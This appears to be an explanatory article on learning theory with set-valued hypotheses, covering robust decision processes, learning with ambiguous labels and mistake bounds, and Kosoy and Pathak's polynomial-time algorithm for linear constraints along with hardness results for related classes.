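The class of all 1-bounded processes is too large to estimate directly, because describing an arbitrary convex set can take infinitely many numbers. Appel and Kosoy avoid this by replacing each process with a much simpler hypothesis. For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis recommends one action and states one constraint on it:

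E[r + f(s′)] ≥ c.

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, f gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and c is a constant. The hypothesis allows any outcome after the other actions.

The worst-case Bellman equation shows why this is enough. The recommended action is the one that achieves the guaranteed value V(s), f is the guaranteed value at the next step, and c is V(s). Every distribution that the original process permits for this action satisfies the constraint, so the simple hypothesis is true whenever the original is. Following the recommendations also guarantees the agent as much as under the original hypothesis, so low regret against the simple hypothesis means low regret against the original.

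In the tiger example, the best action with three years left was to manage the population, which guaranteed a total of about 2.26. Apart from scaling, the simple hypothesis keeps only the statement that, if the conservationists manage the population, this year's reward plus the discounted value of next year's state averages at least 2.26. It leaves out the extinction rates and everything that might happen if the conservationists do nothing.

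The agent now has to learn the S values of f for each of the HS combinations of step and state, or HS² numbers in all. The estimator's total error is accordingly of order HS², up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient is at most of order √(HSA) · ε, if Appel and Kosoy measure errors in a way adapted to this problem. Together these give

√(HSA) · √(HS²) · √T = H√(S³AT).

The constraints on the recommended actions are floors, like the ones that were hard to learn in 100 dimensions. They are easier to learn here because the bound grows with the number of combinations of step, state and action, which is only HSA. They would be hard to learn again in a process with a vast number of states.

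### Several acceptable labels

A simpler use of set-valued hypotheses is to predict labels when more than one may be acceptable. The learner's predictions don't affect what happens next, and Kosoy also leaves out probabilities. In each round, the learner sees an instance x and answers with a set of labels. It then sees one label from h(x), the set of labels that the true hypothesis h allows for x.

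One of Kosoy's applications is compressing a file whose syntax is unknown. In Python, a file that starts with "2=" must continue with another "=". After "2==", many symbols can follow, such as 3 or x, but # cannot. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if it rules out the symbol that comes next, and an underconfidence mistake if it allows a symbol that the syntax forbids. Nobody tells the learner about an underconfidence mistake, because a symbol that doesn't appear might still have been allowed.

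The number of mistakes depends on two measures of the class. The first is the Littlestone dimension, which in classical theory is the number of mistakes an opponent can force by choosing the questions and labels, as long as some hypothesis agrees with all the labels. Here, each whole set h(x) counts as a single label. The second is the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, the counterpart for a learner that sees only one label from each set.

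To calculate the dimension, Kosoy considers a tree of possible questions and observed labels, with one default branch at each question. If the learner left out the label on some branch, the opponent follows that branch, and the answer is overconfident. Otherwise the opponent follows the default branch, and the answer is underconfident if the hypothesis at the end of the path excludes one of the labels offered. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that such a tree can force on every path. Kosoy proves that, for trees no deeper than T, this number equals the fewest mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee over T rounds.

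In the version Kosoy presented at the COLT conference in 2026, the results for a finite set of labels fall into three groups.

| Ambiguous dimension | Littlestone dimension | Mistakes in T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | No more than a fixed number |
| Infinite | Finite | About √T, up to logarithmic factors |
| Infinite | Infinite | Proportional to T |

The middle row has no counterpart in classical theory, where the number of mistakes either stays bounded or grows in proportion to T. In Kosoy's example, the instances are the whole numbers and the labels are 0 and 1. Under hypothesis k, only label 1 is possible at instance k, and both labels are possible at every other instance. If the learner saw the whole set of possible labels after each round, it could make only one mistake by answering {0, 1} for every new instance and remembering the correction.

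But the learner sees only one label. If an instance has come up many times, always with label 1, the learner can't tell whether 0 is impossible or just hasn't appeared yet. A reasonable rule is to answer {0, 1} until an instance has produced 100 ones and no zeros, and then to answer {1}. The learner then makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes at the special instance. An opponent can force overconfidence mistakes elsewhere but needs 101 rounds for each, so the learner makes at most 199 mistakes in total over 10,000 rounds. By Kosoy's lower bound, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

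With only n instances and n hypotheses of this kind, the ambiguous dimension is n − 1. A thousand hypotheses can therefore force 999 mistakes in a long enough run, whereas the classical dimension of any thousand hypotheses is at most 9. The class is in the top row of the table, but its fixed number of mistakes is large.

For shorter runs, Kosoy gives an algorithm that weights the hypotheses the data haven't refuted. A hypothesis gains weight whenever the learner's answer would have been underconfident if that hypothesis were true. This protects the learner against repeating the same mistake under one hypothesis. Exponential weights does the reverse, reducing a strategy's weight after a loss. With 1,000 hypotheses of the kind above, 10,000 rounds and the best setting, the learner drops a label from its answer once hypotheses with about 1.8 per cent of the weight exclude it, and makes at most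 about 750 mistakes.

Kosoy also found an exact link with an older problem called apple tasting, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Any apple-tasting problem can be translated into a problem with ambiguous labels that has the same best possible mistake bound. In both problems, the learner can't detect one kind of mistake from the data.

Other researchers ask the learner for a single answer and count any acceptable label as correct. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David compare three kinds of feedback that the learner could receive after each answer: one correct label, one correct label plus whether its own answer was right, or the whole set of correct labels.

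The bound on a learner's mistakes can depend heavily on the feedback it gets. Suppose a class of 1,000 hypotheses contains the true one. A learner that sees only one correct label after each answer can choose an answer that all surviving hypotheses accept, if there is one, and that answer will be correct. If there isn't one, the label it sees must rule out at least one hypothesis, so it makes at most 999 mistakes. A learner that sees the whole set of correct labels can choose a label from the set predicted by the largest number of surviving hypotheses. If the answer is wrong, the revealed set rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes.

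*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that what can be learned also depends on the feedback when examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If the learner sees the whole set of correct answers, or only whether its own answer was acceptable, generalised versions of the classical dimensions describe what it can learn. If it sees one correct label for each example, what it can learn depends on a different class derived from the original one.

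Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David also consider agnostic learning, in which no hypothesis in the class has to be true. Kosoy's mistake bounds all require a true hypothesis. Extending them to the agnostic case is an open problem, and Kosoy reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't work for it.

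## Can such learning be done with feasible computation?

Such learning is computationally feasible for one class of linear constraints. In a preprint of October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm for this class that runs in polynomial time and keeps its maximin regret to about √T over T rounds. They also prove that several small extensions of the class have no efficient algorithm, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

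Running time matters more here than in most of learning theory, because agents need partial hypotheses mainly when they can't compute with complete ones. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that an agent can usually plan well only with hypotheses it can feasibly simulate, so nobody can assume its hypothesis class contains the true environment. A method that needed unlimited computation to learn constraints would be of little use to such an agent.

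The guarantees for the earlier algorithms don't address computation. The Robust Universal Estimator keeps a bettor for every hypothesis, so a grid with 100 values for each of ten unknown constants needs 10^20 bettors. IUCB has to search all the remaining hypotheses for the most favourable one, and Kosoy left open when a program can do this efficiently. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that classical learning theory's standard test of learnability also ignores running time, and that a naive learner goes through every hypothesis in turn.

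Giving up realisability can also make the computation harder. If some plane separates two groups of points perfectly, a program can find one quickly. If none does, finding the plane that misclassifies the fewest points is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow.

### What counts as efficient

Each learning problem comes with a description φ, which gives the dimensions, the reward function and so on. Let |φ| be its length. An efficient learner in Kosoy and Pathak's sense has a running time that is polynomial in |φ| and T, and its regret satisfies

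regret ≤ P(|φ|) · T^(1 − α)

for some polynomial P and some fixed α above zero.

Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would not be enough. Suppose a problem has a description of length 50, and exhaustive search solves it in 2^50 steps, or about 10^15. A learner could play a fixed arm in every run shorter than 2^50 rounds and search exhaustively in longer runs. It would then learn nothing in any run that could ever take place. Its running time would still be polynomial in T, because it searches only when T is at least the number of steps, and its regret would still count as sublinear, because that condition concerns only what happens as T grows without limit.

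Kosoy and Pathak's definition excludes this ploy, known as Pitt's delaying trick. In a run of T rounds, with T just under 2^|φ|, the learner's regret is proportional to T, so P(|φ|) would have to grow like 2^(α|φ|), faster than any polynomial.

### The tractable class

In the class that Kosoy and Pathak solve, every arm x is a point in a ball, and so is every outcome y. After rescaling, both balls have radius 1. The reward is a·x + b·y for known vectors a and b. A hypothesis consists of two matrices B and C and a vector d, and it permits every distribution whose average outcome m satisfies

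Bx + Cm + d = 0.

The agent knows a and b but not B, C or d. As in Kosoy's earlier linear class, a condition on angles keeps the permitted outcomes from running nearly parallel to the boundary of the ball.

This class is narrow. The arm and the outcome must contribute to the reward separately, which excludes the traffic example. The total wait there is the number of trips multiplied by a quantity that depends on the lights.

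The agent can transfer what it learns from one arm to another. It combines the number 1, the arm x and the average outcome m into a vector w = (1, x, m). For a given hypothesis, all the permitted vectors lie in one linear subspace. If the agent knows a permitted outcome for each of two arms, the midpoint of the two vectors gives it a permitted outcome for the arm halfway between them.

### Fixed blocks

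Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds. It describes the outcomes seen so far by an ellipsoid, the set of vectors w with

wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1,

where the matrix V starts as the identity divided by n. The ellipsoid is therefore a small ball of radius 1/√n at first. Each block has three steps.

1. If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, the agent chooses such an arm. Otherwise, it finds the lowest reward that each arm has inside the ellipsoid, and chooses the arm for which this is highest.
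2. It plays the arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the vector w for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, the block was a surprise, and the agent adds wwᵀ to V. This stretches the ellipsoid far enough to include w.

The agent chooses an arm optimistically, because it assumes that the environment can do only what it has already done, or some combination of those things.

Suppose arms and outcomes are numbers between −1 and 1, the reward is the outcome, and arm x always has an average outcome of −x/2, which the agent doesn't know. The agent plays a million rounds in blocks of 10,000, so the ellipsoid starts with a radius of 0.01. Every w has a length of at least 1, so the ellipsoid contains no outcome for any arm at first. The agent starts with arm 1 and sees an average of about −0.5. It next tries arm −1 and sees about 0.5. Apart from noise, the stretched ellipsoid now contains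 the correct average outcome for every arm, although the agent has tried only two. The agent settles on arm −1, having lost 10,000 points in the first block compared with playing that arm from the start.

The general bound is the sum of two losses. The first comes from surprises. Each surprise at least doubles the determinant of V, which multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least √2. The vectors w have length at most √3, which limits how much the volume can grow, so there are at most about q(4 + 2 log₂ n) surprises, where q is the number of coordinates in w. The loss in each surprising block may be proportional to n, so the total loss from surprises is about n log n.

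The agent also loses some reward to noise in the blocks without a surprise. The average of n outcomes has an error of about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid also stays within about 1/√n of the permitted subspace. The lowest reward inside it is therefore at most slightly below an arm's true worst-case value. In a block without a surprise, the average outcome was inside the ellipsoid, so the agent earned at least the highest score it had calculated, which is at least the maximin value minus about 1/√n. Over T rounds, this loss can add up to about T/√n.

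Ignoring logarithms, the two terms are equal when n = T/√n, which gives n = T^(2/3). Both are then of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 when T is a million rounds.

### Stopping blocks early

In the example, the agent plays arm 1 for 10,000 rounds, though far fewer would have shown that it was a poor choice. Kosoy and Pathak's better algorithm reduces this waste by changing both the score and the block length.

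The new score doesn't exclude outcomes outside the ellipsoid but adds a penalty to them:

U(x) = min over y of [r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)], where p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w.

The minimum is over every outcome in the ball. If an arm is unlike anything the agent has tried, p is large for all its outcomes, so its score is high and the agent tries it. V now starts as the identity matrix.

The agent recalculates the average outcome after every round and ends the block as soon as n · p reaches 1, where n is the number of rounds in the block so far. It then adds n · wwᵀ to V. The block ends almost at once if the average is far outside the ellipsoid, but continues if the average is only slightly unusual. The factor n gives long blocks more weight because their averages are less noisy.

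With λ at 1,000, the agent in the example leaves arm 1 after one round, then returns for blocks of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. After N rounds on arm 1, the penalty adds about 1,000/N to that arm's score. The arm earns 1 point less per round than arm −1, so the agent abandons it once the addition falls below 1. If every outcome equals its average, this happens after 1,023 rounds on arm 1, and the agent loses 1,023 points, about a tenth of its loss with fixed blocks.

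To bound the loss in general, Kosoy and Pathak show that, with high probability, an outcome's reward falls short of the arm's worst-case value by at most c√p. The number c depends on the dimensions and the geometry, and only logarithmically on T. For every p,

c√p ≤ λp + c²/(4λ).

Because the agent plays the arm with the highest score, its average reward in a block is below the maximin value by at most the right-hand side. A block of n rounds therefore loses at most λnp + nc²/(4λ). The stopping rule keeps np at or below 4, so the first term costs at most 4λ however long the block lasts. Each completed block again at least doubles the determinant of V, which limits the number of blocks to the order of log T. The total is then about

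λ log T + T/λ,

and setting λ to √T makes it about √T, up to logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak state that GPT-6 Astra, an AI model made by OpenAI, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T when they gave it their notes.

As with ordinary bandits, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If each outcome is 1 or −1 and the average outcome is either 0.001 · x or −0.001 · x, the agent can't reliably tell which rule holds after a million rounds. The rules have opposite best arms, so under at least one of them the agent loses on the order of 1,000 points, or √T for T = 1,000,000.

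The constants in the upper bound are large. In the example with the rule −x/2, the theorem guarantees nothing useful until about 70 billion rounds, although the calculation above gives a loss of only about 1,000 points in a million rounds.

### Choosing an arm in polynomial time

Updating V and checking whether to stop are easy computations, but finding the arm with the highest score is difficult, because each arm's score is the result of a minimisation and there are infinitely many arms.

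Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimisation into a maximisation. The penalty can be written as

λ · wᵀV⁻¹w = max over z of [z·w − zᵀVz/(4λ)].

For example, if w is the single number 0.1, V is 1 and λ is 1,000, the penalty is 10. On the right, z = 200 gives 20 − 10 = 10, and every other z gives less.

The score is now a minimum over outcomes of a maximum over z. A minimax theorem allows the two to change places. Once z is fixed, the outcome y appears only in the term (b + z_D)·y, where z_D is the part of z that multiplies y. The lowest value of this term over a ball of radius 1 is minus the length of b + z_D. The minimisation has disappeared, leaving

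U(x) = a·x + max over z of [z₀ + z_X·x − |b + z_D| − zᵀVz/(4λ)],

where z₀ and z_X are the parts of z that multiply 1 and x. The agent can therefore search for the best x and the best z together, in a single maximisation.

Programs can usually solve such problems quickly if the function has a single peak, but the product z_X·x can create several peaks. The problem is still solvable because it has few constraints. Replacing the length |b + z_D| with a new variable turns it into a quadratic programme with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have.

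Bienstock (2014), in *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem*, showed how to solve such programmes for any fixed number of quadratic constraints, if at least one of them confines the variables to an ellipsoid. Bienstock's method relies on Barvinok's earlier procedure for testing whether a system of quadratic equations has a solution on a sphere. The method returns an answer within any chosen error ε, in time polynomial in log(1/ε). Kosoy and Pathak choose ε small enough that the arm's score is within 1/T of the best, which adds at most 1 to the regret over the whole run.

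The agent solves this programme only once per block. In the example with a million rounds, that is at most 61 times.

### Where efficient learning stops

Bienstock notes that even minimising a quadratic function over a ball becomes NP-hard if any number of linear constraints can be added. Corners cause a similar difficulty for learning. The table lists Kosoy and Pathak's results. A simplex is a triangle generalised to any number of dimensions, and a polytope is any convex shape with flat sides.

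| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Bx + Cm + d = 0 | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | The same | Yes, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| Ball | Simplex | The same | No |
| Polytope | Ball | The same | No |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | No |
| Sets of k points | Box | Some coordinates fixed, others free | No, although planning is easy |

Each "no" assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that randomised programs can't solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time. It also concerns the hardest problems of each kind as their size grows, so particular problems may still be easy.

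For every row except the last, the proofs show that even planning is hard, where planning means finding the best arm for a known hypothesis. Learning must then be hard too, because an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. The planner could run the learner against a simulated environment that always responds with the worst outcome the hypothesis permits. Because the learner has low regret, most of the arms it plays must be nearly optimal, so an arm from a random round would probably be a good plan.

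**Outcomes in a simplex.** The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The outcome contains a pair of non-negative shares for each vertex. The hypothesis sets the difference between the two shares in each pair to a linear function of the arm, and the reward is the sum of all the shares. In the worst case, one share in each pair is zero, so the guaranteed reward is the sum of the absolute values of these differences. To make that sum large, the agent has to choose a sign for each vertex, which amounts to dividing the vertices into two groups.

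This result affects the ordinary case where there are finitely many possible outcomes. A probability distribution over those outcomes is a point in a simplex, so the difficulty can arise whenever there are many outcomes and the arms fill a high-dimensional ball.

**Arms in a polytope.** MAX-CUT also appears when the arms form a cube. An arm gives each point i of the graph a number x_i between −1 and 1. For each join between points i and j, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the outcome at γ(x_i − x_j), where γ is a small known constant. One further coordinate, s, is free, and the reward is s. The outcome must lie in a ball of radius 1, so the worst permitted reward is

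s = −√(1 − γ² Σ(x_i − x_j)²),

where the sum runs over all the joins. To get the best guarantee, the agent has to make the sum as large as possible, which leaves s the least room to fall. The sum is largest at some corner of the cube, where every x_i is 1 or −1. The corner divides the points into two groups, and each join between the groups contributes 4.

For a triangle with γ = 1/12, putting all three points in one group gives a sum of 0 and guarantees −1. Separating one point from the other two gives a sum of 8 and guarantees about −0.972, the best possible. A cube for n points has 2n sides but 2^n corners, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the best corner for every graph.

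**Trilinear constraints.** Here the arms and the outcomes fill balls, but the matrix C may depend on the arm. The constraints are linear in the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome separately. Kosoy's example of a line that turns with the arm has trilinear constraints, though it is small enough to handle with a grid.

Being able to multiply an outcome by the arm lets a designer build complicated functions in stages. In Kosoy and Pathak's construction, one group of outcome coordinates is proportional to the arm's coordinates. A second group consists of the first group's coordinates multiplied by the arm's, and a third consists of the second group's multiplied by the arm's again. A linear reward can then be any cubic function of the arm, up to scaling. They choose one whose maximum reveals the size of the graph's largest clique, which is NP-hard to find. Every arm in this construction has exactly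 one permitted average outcome, so the difficulty does not come from the adversary.

Kosoy's earlier linear class allows such constraints, so under the same assumption about NP, no efficient version of IUCB can exist for the whole class.

**A case with easy planning but hard learning.** In the last case, each arm is a set of k points out of n, and each such set also has a hypothesis. The outcome gives every pair of points a number between 0 and 1. The hypothesis for a set U fixes this number at 1 for all pairs inside U and leaves it free for the others. The agent's reward is the average of these numbers over the pairs inside the set it chooses. An agent that knows U gets a reward of 1 by choosing U.

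Suppose the environment shows the same graph every round, giving 1 for each joined pair and 0 for the rest. If the graph has a clique of k points, these outcomes are consistent with the hypothesis for that clique, which guarantees a reward of 1. The agent can earn 1 only by playing a clique. It sees the entire graph in the first round, so with unlimited computation it would lose at most 1 unit of reward. But with 100 points and k = 20, there are about 5 × 10^20 sets to consider, and later rounds add no information. Any efficient learner would therefore also have to find cliques efficiently.

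### Open questions about efficiency

Kosoy and Pathak ask which other classes have efficient learners, and whether access to some natural set of oracles would guarantee that a class has one. The clique example shows that a planning oracle isn't enough.

They also point out that Appel and Kosoy don't address efficiency in their general framework. In every round, Estimations to Decisions has to find the best random mixture of actions against every weighting of the remaining hypotheses, and its estimator has to update a bettor for each hypothesis. Nobody has yet shown whether the ellipsoid method can replace these steps outside its own class.

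For robust decision processes, a grid over the hypotheses quickly becomes too large to compute with. With five steps and five states, even the simplified hypotheses contain 125 unknown numbers, so a grid of ten values for each has 10^125 points. The older algorithm by Tian and colleagues needs far less computation, since it stores only a value and a set of action weights for each step and state, but its regret bound grows like T^(2/3). It remains unclear whether a feasible algorithm can reach the √T rate.

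Those processes restart after every episode. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, when mistakes can be permanent, approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic ordinary hypotheses. The same difficulty would apply to an algorithm for all set-valued hypotheses.
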